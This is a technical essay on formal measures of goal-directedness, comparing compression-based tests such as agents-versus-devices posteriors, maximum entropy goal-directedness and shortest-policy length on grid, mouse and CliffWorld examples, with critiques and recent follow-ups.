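The formula deals less well with an agent that takes a wrong action at all 20 steps. That record takes 38.1 bits to encode, including the goal, which is less than 40. The uniform average over ε gives weight to agents that choose the best move less often than chance, and over longer records the saving grows by about 0.4 bits a step. An agent that reliably avoids the magenta balloon would therefore get credit for seeking it. Limiting ε to at most 3/4 would prevent this in cells with a single best move, but it would make the formula less tidy. A Boltzmann model with positive β doesn't have the problem.

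Orseau and colleagues describe the idealised version of their method, which uses a simplicity prior over all computable reward functions, as inverting AIXI. Their experiments weight the four balloons equally, so they test the averaging and the model of mistakes but not the simplicity prior.

### Scoring the reactive rules

Orseau and colleagues call the goal-free alternative a device. Their device model has 24 contexts, one for each pairing of last action and cell ahead. In each context, it starts with all four actions equally likely and learns as it goes. If a context has already come up m times and the system took an action k of those times, the model gives that action probability (k + 1)/(m + 4). The product of these probabilities along the record equals the record's probability averaged over every possible set of action probabilities with a uniform prior, so this too is a marginal likelihood.

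The first visit to a context takes 2 bits to encode, the same as a random choice, and later visits take fewer bits as the action is repeated. Following the same rule six times in one context takes 6.4 bits instead of 12. A tight square loop of 25 steps would use four contexts about six times each and take about 26 bits, compared with 50 for random choice. The total already includes the bits needed to learn the rules, so there is no separate table to encode.

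The last step weighs the goal-based model and the device model equally beforehand and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the marginal likelihood under the four goals, and M_d is the marginal likelihood under the devices. Each bit by which the goals shorten the record doubles the odds that the system is an agent. The logarithm of these odds is the compression gain. Here the device model is the goal-free model, and the gain pools all the goals instead of using only the best one.

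The posterior is a poor measure of the degree of goal-directedness because a ten-bit advantage already pushes it past 99.9%, after which it can hardly rise. Orseau and colleagues note that the negative logarithms are usually more informative than the probabilities, and they are the better figures to compare here.

### Hand-made paths

The experimenters steered the triangle along paths they chose, and in one case let it move at random. The results show whether the method agrees with intuition on clear cases, but they don't test it on a learned policy. Orseau and colleagues give the negative log-likelihood of each path in nats, the natural-logarithm unit, equal to about 1.44 bits. Lower values mean a shorter description. The last column converts the difference into bits.

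| Path | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Bits the goals save over the device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | −28.1 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Slow route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | 16.6 |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | −36.7 |
| Switching goals, with a switching prior | 64.5 | 30.3 | 49.3 |
| Switching goals, without it | 64.5 | 92.1 | −39.9 |
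| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | −3.6 |

The signs of the scores agree with what most people would say about these paths, but their sizes need careful interpretation. The slow route takes 66 steps to a balloon that the triangle could have reached in 36, yet it scores higher than the direct route to another balloon. This is partly because the slow route is long, and even a goal that fits the path only moderately well saves about a quarter of a bit at each step. The device model also predicts the direct route fairly well, since a rule such as "keep going until there is a wall" predicts much of a walk down corridors. The total score therefore measures how much evidence the observer has, and is a poor measure of how well the system pursues its goal.

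Orseau and colleagues argue that the reactive rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" accounts for the wall-following path without any intention, though they admit that one may be tempted to say the triangle "wants to avoid walls". They may well be right, but the numbers can't confirm this because avoiding walls is not among the four goals. The 45.6 nats show only that none of the balloons explains the path.

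The path that changes direction shows how much a richer set of goals can matter. The triangle sets off towards one balloon and turns towards the green one before arriving. Measured against any single balloon, the path looks very inefficient, and the device model describes it in far fewer bits. Baker and colleagues, who studied how people infer one another's goals, had observed that people often change goals partway. Orseau and colleagues built on this with a switching prior, which allows the goal to change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). A record with no change needs at most log(t + 1) extra bits, and each change adds about log(t + 1) bits plus the bits needed to name a new goal, or around 6 bits in total at step 20. On this path the switching prior shortens the description by 89 bits, which makes the agent model the better fit. A system that changed its goal at every step would still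 take more bits to describe than random choice, so the prior doesn't make everything an agent.

The switching prior doesn't combine well with the averaging formula, so in this case Orseau and colleagues replaced the integral with 50 evenly spaced values of ε. They say this is good enough for records of up to a few hundred steps.

The posterior probability that the random path came from a device is 92%. But choosing each action with equal probability would encode the 100 steps in 138.6 nats, which is less than either the device or the agent model needs. Orseau and colleagues say that random behaviour is hard to explain as a device or as an agent, but the posterior covers only those two options. If random choice were a third option with equal prior weight, it would get about 95% of the posterior. The 37.5 nats for circling are also worse than the 34.7 for random choice. The posterior alone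 doesn't show this, so it is worth reporting the random baseline next to it.

### The verdict depends on the device class

Different devices would have given different scores for the same paths. If the device received the direction of the magenta balloon as input, "step towards it" would be a reactive rule with one entry for each direction, and it would predict the direct route nearly as well as the goal does. If the device received only its own position in the grid, every new cell would be a new context, and the action there would take 2 bits to encode. On a path that never crosses itself, this device could not beat random choice, whatever the system was doing. The position table is therefore weaker than the 24-context model on a single path, even though it has far more entries.

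Admitting every computable device does not avoid the choice of device class. Orseau and colleagues consider doing this with Solomonoff's mixture of all programs, which gives a program of length L bits weight 2^(−L). Some of those programs contain a planner, so the mixture can imitate any agent with a constant number of extra bits. If the planner takes c bits, the device mixture assigns every record at least 2^(−c) times the probability that the agent mixture assigns it. The odds in favour of "agent" can then never exceed 2^c, however long the observer watches, but the odds in favour of "device" have no such limit.

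The limit has little effect on short records, because the largest saving in the table is 49 bits and a planner written as an ordinary program takes several hundred. It matters for long records and large environments, where a goal should have the clearest advantage.

Orseau and colleagues propose a speed prior as a "(somewhat) more computable choice". It penalises a program for its running time as well as its length. A device that imitates an agent has to do the agent's planning, and the penalty for that computation weakens the limit. This creates the opposite problem, because the agent mixture is not penalised for planning. Any device can be described as an agent with a tailor-made reward for doing whatever the device would do. That description is nearly as short as the device's own and avoids the time penalty, so everything could look like an agent.

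Orseau and colleagues correct for this by lowering the prior weight of agents, for example by giving a reward of length L a weight of 2^(−2L) instead of 2^(−L). The penalty for the tailor-made reward is then twice the length of the device, so the device wins as long as its time penalty is smaller than its own length. But the correction also doubles the penalty for goals that the agent really pursues. The penalty for naming cell 37 would be 14 bits instead of 7, and a complicated goal would have to save twice its own length. Orseau and colleagues offer the factor of 2 as an example and do not derive it, and none of the six paths tests it because their four goals have equal weights.

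*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) contains a result that bears on *Agents and Devices*, which Simon McGregor also worked on. It proves that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some combination of goal and environment. The proof constructs an environment in which the first departure from the policy makes success impossible. The paper calls this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and names the Bayesian test for agents as an approach that has to overcome it.

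The theorem is less of a problem for a test that counts bits, because an environment built this way has to contain the whole policy, as a rigged prior does in Kosoy's definition. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework cannot determine which attribution is better or more natural for a given system, and that this leaves out an essential part of Dennett's idea. They also regard a mechanical description and a goal-based one as two explanations of the same behaviour, whereas *Agents and Devices* treats them as rival hypotheses whose posterior probabilities add up to 1. Comparing code lengths does not require the descriptions to be rivals, because one can be shorter without the other being false.

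Another objection concerns how finely to state a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how an observer could tell the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin, and they doubt that anyone can list goals precisely enough outside toy examples. A marginal likelihood partly answers the first question. The more specific goal takes more bits to state, so it gets less weight if it predicts nothing extra. If the evidence doesn't distinguish the two goals, both stay in the sum and the observer doesn't have to choose. The problem of listing goals remains, and a list of four balloons doesn't address it.

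### Behavioural cloning as the goal-free model

A goal-free baseline with 24 contexts is modest. A much stronger one is behavioural cloning, which trains a neural network to predict actions from recorded behaviour, without modelling a reward. The most informative comparison is in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, where Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) predicted the moves of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. They scored the predictions by cross-entropy, which is the average code length per action.

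In all three kitchen layouts, a Boltzmann model with the game's true reward predicted people's actions no better than random choice. The same was true of a policy that Laidlaw and Dragan had trained to play the game as well as possible. Behavioural cloning did far better than either. An observer who used the Boltzmann model to test whether a goal compresses this behaviour would conclude that it does not, even though the people were fairly obviously trying to make soup.

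Laidlaw and Dragan attribute the failure to the model of mistakes. A Boltzmann policy makes each mistake independently, while people repeat the same ones. In the paper's example, somebody takes route A to work four days in a row although route B is shorter. The Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it assumes that past actions carry no information about the next one once the state is known. The epsilon-greedy model in *Agents and Devices* raises its estimate of ε after the four suboptimal choices, but it doesn't predict that the next mistake will be route A again.

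The remedy is to keep the reward but change the distribution. The probability of a whole policy is proportional to the exponential of β times its expected return, relative to a base distribution over policies, and the observer updates this distribution after every action. After the walker takes route A, the model predicts route A again. In Overcooked, this model predicted people nearly as well as cloning did, though cloning needed a separate collection of human games. It learned each player's habits within a single episode of less than three minutes.

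Some of the improvement comes from learning the player's habits rather than from the goal. The base distribution is a random draw of action probabilities in each state, and setting β to zero removes the reward and leaves only this distribution. The result is a learner of the same type as the device mixture of Orseau and colleagues, with game states as contexts. Comparing the full model with its β = 0 version shows how much the reward contributes, whereas the comparison with cloning measures both effects together.

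The weights of the cloned network hold a great deal of information about how people play Overcooked, which the cross-entropy doesn't count. Cloning is a very strong baseline if the weights count as background knowledge, like the planner, but including them may make the description very long for a record of a few minutes. A score computed against a cloned policy means little unless the observer says whether the description includes the weights.

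The learned reward can also become so complex that it is no longer a goal in any useful sense. Laidlaw and Dragan observe that learning a reward model with high enough capacity becomes equivalent to imitation learning. The neural network is then another tailor-made reward.

The amount of data the observer has should also affect which model does better. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, compared the two kinds of model in a driving simulator, where a robot car had to merge in front of a simulated human driver. One version of the robot assumed that the driver maximised a weighted sum of features, such as distance from other cars, and learned the weights by inverse reinforcement learning. The other fitted a neural network to the driver's actions. The network needed about ten times as much data to do as well, and only did so when its training data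 included merges by a robot that already followed the best plan. When trained on ordinary driving, it never learned that the driver would slow down to make room.

This evidence is indirect, since Swamy and colleagues measured the robot's reward rather than code length. The simulated driver also matched the assumptions of the reward-based model exactly. When they changed the driver, for instance by adding blind spots or making it aggressive, the reward-based robot still did well, but partly because its wrong predictions happened to compensate for its short planning horizon. They expect that a network would usually overtake the reward-based model with enough of the right data. If so, assuming a goal should save the most bits near the beginning of a record, and a flexible goal-free model should make up some of the difference as the record grows.

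Swamy and colleagues also found that the reward-based model usually transferred better to drivers it had not been trained on. An observer could use this by fitting both models in one environment and counting bits in another, where a memorised habit is less likely to help. But two agents with the same record and different beliefs about the world can act differently once the environment changes, so a poor prediction there may mean that the observer inferred the right goal but was wrong about the agent's beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well behaviour alone can predict what an agent will do in a new environment, assuming that the agent is guided by an internal model of the world.

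## How much of an agent's behaviour does a given reward predict?

Orseau and colleagues average over several candidate goals, but an observer often has one reward in mind, such as the one used in training, and wants to know how much of the behaviour it accounts for. MacDermott and colleagues designed maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) for this case. MEG is a prediction gain with random choice as the goal-free model. It measures how many fewer nats are needed to encode an episode of the agent's actions when the reward is used to predict them.

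### The most random policy at each level of return

A reward predicts an agent's actions only when combined with a model of how well the agent pursues it. Many policies collect the same return, or total reward over an episode, so the observer has to pick one of them as the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy, proposed by Edwin Jaynes in 1957. Under this principle, the observer chooses the most random distribution that fits what they know, because any other choice would add an assumption. Randomness here means entropy, the average number of nats needed to encode the policy's own actions.

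For every level of expected return that some policy can reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. The resulting family runs from the worst possible agent to the best. The score comes from whichever member of the family predicts the real agent most accurately:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_t ( log π′(a_t | s_t) − log(1/|A|) ) ]

U is the total reward, Π_U is the family of most random policies, |A| is the number of available actions, and E_π is the average over episodes in which the agent follows its policy π. The first logarithm measures how well π′ predicted each action, and the second is the score for choosing at random.

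In an MDP, every member of the family is a Boltzmann policy with its own β, so searching the family amounts to fitting one number. A β of zero means random choice, a large positive β means nearly optimal behaviour, and a negative β means that the agent steers away from reward. The action values differ from the ones Ramachandran and Amir use. Theirs assume that the agent acts optimally after the current step. In MEG, the agent is expected to stay as random as it is now, and the values include a bonus for that randomness:

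Q_t(s, a) = r_t + E[ (1/β) log Σ_b exp(β Q_{t+1}(s′, b)) ]

Here r_t is the reward at step t and s′ is the next state. The calculation starts at the last step, where the value is just the reward, and works backwards.

To fit β, the algorithm starts with a guess, calculates the values and the Boltzmann policy, and compares the policy's average return with the agent's. It raises β if the agent's return is higher and lowers β if the agent's return is lower. The gap between the two returns equals the slope of the predictive score as a function of β, and the score has a single peak, so the search ends where the returns are equal.

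Under a Boltzmann policy of this type, the log probability of an action is β times the difference between the action's value and the state's value. When we add these differences over an episode and average, the intermediate state values cancel, leaving β times the agent's expected return minus a term that depends only on β and the environment. Two agents with the same average return therefore get the same score for a given reward, even if they behave very differently. The score also rises steadily as the return moves away from that of a random agent in either direction.

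A second algorithm handles the case where the observer doesn't know the reward. It takes a class of rewards with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network that assigns a number to each state, and adjusts the parameters and β together. If the reward is a table with one number per state, each update raises the numbers of states the agent visits more often than the model predicts and lowers the numbers of states the agent visits less often. The score for the class is the highest score of any reward in it. With a neural network, the search can get stuck at a local peak, so the algorithm gives only a lower bound on this score.

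### A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a mouse in the middle of a small grid. Cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse knows which side, makes a single move, and gets a reward of +1 if it reaches the cheese and −1 otherwise.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Under a Boltzmann model, the odds of going the right way are exp(2β) to 1, because the rewards for the two directions, 1 and −1, differ by 2. The mouse's actual odds are 4 to 1, so the best-fitting β is log 2, about 0.69. With that β, the model predicts the mouse's moves with an average log probability of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform prediction gives log ½ = −0.69. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always finds the cheese is predicted perfectly in the limit of infinite β, so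 its MEG is 0.69.

A mouse that always goes left is just as predictable, but its score for cheese is zero. It gets the cheese half the time, as often as a mouse that moves at random, so the best-fitting β is zero and the cheese reward doesn't help predict its behaviour.

Fitting β also keeps the score from depending on the scale of the reward. Under the simpler approach, which fixes β at 1 in the Boltzmann formula, doubling the reward changes the score, although wanting cheese "twice as much" means nothing when cheese is the only thing at stake. For the mouse that always finds the cheese, the average log probability rises from −0.13 to −0.018. For the 80% mouse, it falls from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than random choice. With a fitted β, doubling the reward halves β and leaves the predictions unchanged.

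### Adding the length of the reward

Subtracting the description length of the reward from MEG gives a compression gain. This step extends the score of MacDermott and colleagues, who do not include it. For the 80% mouse, using the reward to encode its moves saves 0.278 bits per trial. If the reward takes 10 bits to write down and the trials are independent, the savings equal its length after 10 / 0.278 trials, or about 36. With fewer trials, the record of the mouse's moves is shorter without the reward.

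| Share of trials in which the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG (nats per trial) | Bits saved per trial | Trials needed to repay a 10-bit reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | never |
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.029 | 345 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.278 | 36 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.531 | 19 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1 | 10 |

The number of trials needed grows quickly as the mouse becomes less reliable. A drop in reliability from 80% to 60% multiplies it by almost ten, because near 50% the saving per trial is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from 50%.

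The figure of 36 trials is too low because it leaves out the bits needed to encode β. The observer learns the mouse's reliability from the same trials that β then helps to encode. If the observer instead averages over every possible success rate, as Orseau and colleagues do with ε, the code grows by 2 to 3 bits and the break-even point rises to about 46 trials.

The same issue affects MEG when it is estimated from recorded behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues propose replacing the average over the policy with an average over recorded episodes, which they describe as an unbiased estimate. That is true for a fixed β, but fitting β to the same record pushes the score up. A mouse that moves at random for ten trials will, on average, appear to have a MEG of about 0.05 nats per trial, because the record is rarely split exactly five to five. Searching a large class of rewards makes this worse, because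 the search can pick whichever reward fits the chance patterns in the record. Subtracting the reward's length from the score limits the effect.

Instead of a length penalty, MacDermott and colleagues restrict what the reward may depend on. The observer chooses a set of target variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and considers every reward that is a function of them. With one yes-or-no variable there are effectively three rewards, which favour getting the cheese, favour not getting it, or treat both outcomes the same. Specifying one of the three takes 1.6 bits, and using it to predict the 80% mouse saves that many bits in six trials. They mention penalising complex rewards as another way to avoid trivial results but do not develop the idea.

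### Properties of the score

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a reward by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged. Their result does not cover other changes that preserve a reward's optimal policies, such as potential shaping.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also proves that MEG is never negative and never exceeds the number of nats needed to encode the whole episode's actions under random choice. A uniformly random agent scores zero, and an agent reaches the maximum if its policy is the only optimal one for the reward. In the ten-by-ten grid, suppose an agent has six moves to get from cell 97 to cell 37 and receives a reward only if it is there at the end. Only one route works, so an agent that succeeds gets the full 12 bits. From cell 99 with eight moves, 28 routes work. An agent that always takes the same one gets 16 bits minus log₂ 28, or 11.2,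 because the reward does not predict which route it takes. Naming cell 37 takes 7 bits, so even a single trip of either kind gives a positive compression gain over random choice.

Third, an agent has zero MEG with respect to any reward it cannot influence. If none of its decisions affect the reward, all policies earn the same return, and the most random of them chooses uniformly. The family then contains only this uniform policy, which predicts no better than the random baseline.

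MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result about instrumental goals. If an agent's decisions affect a distant outcome only through certain intermediate variables, the agent's MEG for those variables is at least as high as its MEG for the outcome. An agent that strongly pursues an outcome next week is therefore at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state of the world, if its decisions affect the outcome only through that state. This helps an observer who has only a short record of the agent's behaviour, but the observer can't tell from a high score for tomorrow's state whether the agent wants that state for its own sake.

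### Two experiments in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms on CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent must get from the top left corner to the top right, and the rest of the top row is a cliff. At each step, wind has a 0.3 probability of pushing the agent up one square further than it intended. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 everywhere else. To find the best unknown reward, they trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units that assigns a number to each state.

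The first experiment varied how often the agent acts at random, with ε between 0.1 and 0.9. The second used optimal policies but made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three or four, along the top row and down the last column. The table gives the scores in nats, with the unknown-reward scores averaged over several runs.

| Agent | Score for the environment's own reward | Best score found with an unknown reward |
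| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| ε = 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| ε = 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| ε = 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| ε = 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| ε = 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| ε = 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the agent becomes more random, as they should, but the size of the first drop is surprising. If the first experiment used the single goal square, acting at random only 10% of the time cuts the score for the environment's reward from 37.8 to 2.4, while the best unknown reward still scores 26.1. MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss the gap, but the way the measure models mistakes probably explains it. An epsilon-greedy agent is as likely to slip next to the cliff, where a slip loses a lot of reward, as anywhere else.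 The most random policy with the same return makes its mistakes where they lose little reward, so it can be far more random overall, and it predicts the agent's mostly correct moves badly. The neural network can find a different reward under which the agent's slips lose less.

An observer who knew the true reward but looked only at MEG would therefore conclude that an agent that follows the optimal policy nine times out of ten is barely pursuing that reward. MEG shows how surprising the agent's return would be for a random agent, and gives little information about how often the agent makes the right move.

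When the goal grows from one square to three, the score for the environment's reward falls by more than half, although the agent remains optimal throughout. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well on an easier task, so doing well on it is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. The four-square goal is a slight exception, scoring 18.9 against 16.8 for three squares.

The unknown-reward score stays between 32 and 36 because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. A reward for those squares alone predicts its path better than the reward it was optimised for. Subtracting the number of bits needed to write down the reward would not change this, since a shorter list of goal squares needs no more bits than a longer one. If someone blocked the nearest squares, however, an agent pursuing the original reward would go to the others, which the narrower reward would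 not predict.

With a single goal square, the unknown-reward score is 3.5 nats lower than the score for the environment's own reward. A network with 256 hidden units should be able to represent that reward, or something very close to it, on a grid of 40 squares. The search evidently did not find the best reward, so the lower bound can be noticeably loose even on a problem this small.

### Which variables the reward may depend on

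If the reward can depend on the agent's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because a reward can be tailor-made for it. MEG by itself does not rule this out. For example, MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would not be very informative.

Leaving actions out of the target variables helps, but actions can be inferred from states. In a grid without wind, a reward function that depends on both time and cell could give the agent a point for being in exactly the cell it occupies at each step. An agent with a fixed starting cell and a deterministic policy would get nearly the maximum score for that reward, whatever route it took. Like other tailor-made rewards, it would take as long to describe as the list of actions, so the compression gain would still be around zero. A length penalty handles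 such cases without requiring the observer to guess which variables are safe to use as targets.

The opposite mistake is to leave out a variable that the agent cares about, which may make MEG misleadingly low. The mouse that always goes left scores zero for cheese and 0.69 for its own position. The score can also depend on how many values a variable can take. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend reading MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and warn that a lack of evidence does not imply a lack of goals.

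Position also scores highly for the always-left mouse because MEG compares the reward's predictions only with random choice. The device mixture of Orseau and colleagues would soon predict this mouse's behaviour equally well.

MEG ignores the sign of a reward, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues think this makes some sense, because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. They also offer an alternative in which the score is negative whenever the agent's expected return is below that of random choice.

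MEG also depends on which states the agent visits. Two policies that differ only in the starting state can take the agent to different parts of the environment and have scores that are arbitrarily far apart. An agent that takes one wrong turn into a region where no action matters would score close to zero, even if it would pursue the goal perfectly from anywhere else. A reward may also predict an agent very well in one environment only because it happens to coincide there with the agent's real goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring MEG after deliberate changes to the environment, which could separate such a reward from the real goal, but leave this to future work. The observer would have to run policies in the environment, which MEG already requires.

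### Mice without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard criticise MEG with several variations on the mouse example. In one, the grid contains no cheese. Every strategy is equally good, so random wandering is indistinguishable from the best way of pursuing cheese. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

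The formula does not support this reading, although the informal definition invites it. In a grid with no cheese, all policies have the same expected reward, so MEG is zero by the result on causal influence. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the result, but object that zero is also the highest possible score in that grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. The behaviours do score equally, but MEG counts nats saved relative to random choice, so a score of zero in any grid means that the reward saves nothing.

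The black hole is a slightly harder case. The mouse chooses its direction, so a causal diagram could show an arrow from its decision to its fate, and the stated condition for a score of zero would then not apply. The score is still zero, because the proof uses only the fact that every policy has the same expected reward, which is true here too. The score changes if the reward can depend on something the mouse controls, such as the side from which it falls in. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that the verdict depends on how the observer describes the situation, and MacDermott and colleagues concede this when they warn about the choice of variables.

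Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) reach a similar conclusion about constant rewards in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. Under their basic definition, a constant reward makes everything count as an agent but predicts nothing of substance. They call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the rest of the system. The mouse that always goes left would fail this test if nothing could make it turn right.

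The example without cheese supports a better objection. A mouse that searches an empty grid thoroughly seems to be looking for cheese, yet its MEG for cheese is zero because MEG evaluates behaviour against the real environment and the mouse is wrong about it. A mouse whose faulty sense of smell reliably sends it to the wrong side scores 0.69, but only with a negative β.

Rajcic and Søgaard's last example has two mice and one piece of cheese. The mice decide at the same time and each can see the other's decision, so each decision depends on the other. This creates a loop in the causal diagram, which MEG does not allow. They conclude that mutual influence makes the calculation intractable. That is true of a full solution in which each mouse reasons about the other's reasoning, but an observer could still calculate the first mouse's MEG by treating the second mouse's policy as a fixed part of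 the environment. The result would describe the first mouse's behaviour only against that opponent, and it could change if the opponent did.

### What researchers have tried since

The closest follow-ups from 2025 and 2026 measure different quantities rather than extending the MEG formula. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) object that earlier measures, including MEG, often equate goal-directedness with performance. The objection is correct for a known reward, because MEG then depends on the agent only through its return. Tom Everitt also co-developed MEG.

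Their alternative compares the agent's return with the return it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

GD = (agent's return − random return) / (best return given the agent's abilities − random return)

A score of 1 means that the agent made full use of its abilities, even if it did badly, and a negative score means that it did worse than random choice. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and the model can measure them only with some error. With four blocks, a random pair averages 15 centimetres and the best pair 17. If a model measures well enough to average 16.8 centimetres but averages 16.2, it gains 1.2 of the 1.8 centimetres it could have gained over a random pair, so its score is 0.67.

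Everitt and colleagues estimated that skill by asking each model to measure single blocks, recording its errors, and simulating 10,000 towers with errors of the same size. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step of a larger task. The approach needs tasks that divide neatly into parts, and it assumes the experimenter assigned the goal. It also doesn't measure description length, so it can't show whether a goal describes the agent more briefly than an alternative would.

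*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* addresses the problem of mistaken beliefs by studying how GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, navigates small mazes. The researchers trained classifiers to reconstruct a map of the maze from the model's internal activity, then worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed one. Many of the errors therefore seem to come from an inaccurate map rather than poor navigation.

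Overall, though, the reconstructed map predicts the model's moves less well than the real maze does. In mazes of 11 by 11 cells, 84% of the model's moves were optimal in the real maze and 77% on the map. The researchers suspect that the map loses information when they reduce the model's imprecise representation of its position to a single cell. When they allowed several candidate positions, the map explained a larger share of moves than the real maze did, but more candidates also make it easier for a move to count as right by chance. A score in bits would show this, because each move gets a lower probability when the map permits more of them. The fitting procedure for MEG could use such a map instead of the real environment, with the bits needed to describe the map added to those for the reward.

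## How short is the shortest policy that does as well?

MEG and the marginal likelihood measure prediction, whereas Kosoy's g depends on the length of the shortest policy that serves a goal at least as well as the agent does. No program can find that policy in general, but the length of any policy that does as well as the agent is an upper bound on the shortest length. An observer who misses a shorter policy will therefore overestimate g. If the search is weak or the language describes policies inefficiently, almost any trained agent can look goal-directed.

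### One agent in three languages

The length of the shortest policy that does as well depends heavily on the language used to describe policies. Take the grid agent that heads for cell 37. In a language of lookup tables, every policy takes 200 bits, so naming the agent's goal appears to save 193 of them.

Suppose the observer writes policies as decision trees instead. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the state until it reaches a leaf, which names an action. Here each question compares the row or the column with a cut-off. A tree with three questions and four leaves can express the rule "step toward the target column, then the target row". Each question takes about 5.2 bits: 1 to mark it as a question, 1 to choose row or column, and 3.2 to choose one of nine cut-offs. Each leaf takes 3 bits, 1 to mark it as a leaf and 2 for the action. The whole tree takes about 28 bits.

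No smaller tree in this language does as well, because an agent that takes a shortest route from every cell has to use all four actions, and each action needs its own leaf. A third language could have a single built-in instruction for "step toward a column, then a row", and the policy would then be little more than the target's coordinates.

| Language for policies | Shortest competitor (bits) | Bits saved by naming the goal |
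| --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup tables | 200 | 193 |
| Decision trees | 28 | 21 |
| Built-in "step toward" instruction | about 8 | about 1 |

On a grid of a million cells, the tree grows to only about 48 bits and the name of the goal to 20 bits. The saving is therefore about 28 bits when policies are written as trees, compared with nearly 2 million when they are written as tables.

With walls, a tree would need extra questions for every detour, while the goal would stay as short as before because a planner reads the walls from the map. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) finds that if the best action changes only at regular thresholds, describing the policy takes the same number of bits, up to a constant, as describing the boundaries between regions where the action stays the same. The open grid has four such regions. If the regions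 break into ever more fragments, the policy can become as complicated as the full table of state values.

In the extreme case, an environment's transition probabilities are drawn at random. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that the optimal policy then contains n log m bits of information about the environment, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. A full lookup table is the same length. Without access to the transition probabilities, no code could shorten such policies on average, but a decoder that had them and a planner would need only the goal.

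### Growing a policy until it catches up

To apply the definition, the observer fixes a reward, finds the best policy of each length, starting with the shortest, and stops at the first one that matches the agent's return. The tree language makes this search easy on the grid. The table shows the number of starting cells, out of 99, from which the best tree of each size takes a shortest route to cell 37.

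| Questions in the tree | Bits | Starting cells served |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 11 | 55 |
| 2 | 19 | 79 |
| 3 | 28 | 99 |

The three-bit policy "always move right" succeeds from the seven cells to the left of the target. If an agent succeeds from 60 cells, a 19-bit policy does as well, however long the agent's own program is. More generally, when the curve of return against policy length reaches the agent's return within a few bits, describing the agent by a goal can't shorten the description. A curve that is still climbing after thousands of bits, when the reward takes only ten bits to describe, suggests that the goal saves many bits in that language.

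Hernández-Orallo (2013) drew an early version of this curve to measure how difficult environments are, in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*. He wrote simple agents for cellular automata in a small programming language, compressed each program to estimate its complexity, and plotted the estimates against reward. An environment counts as easy if many simple policies do well in it.

Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, search for the best decision tree of each depth, where depth is the largest number of questions on any path. In their example of a robot crossing a slippery maze, the optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4, while the best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3. A much shorter policy therefore does as well as an agent that is half a step slower than optimal, so the estimate can depend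 heavily on how closely the shorter policy must match the agent's return.

They distinguish this search from the more common task of finding a small tree for one given policy, which can give a very different answer. In their experiments, a standard solver returned an optimal policy that no tree of depth 5 could represent, although another optimal policy fitted into a tree of depth 2. On one model with a million states, a tool that copies a given optimal policy produced a tree with 393,000 questions. The search found an equally good policy with no questions, which takes the same action everywhere and chooses at random where that action is unavailable. An observer who used only the copying tool would have credited the goal with a large saving in description length that does not exist.

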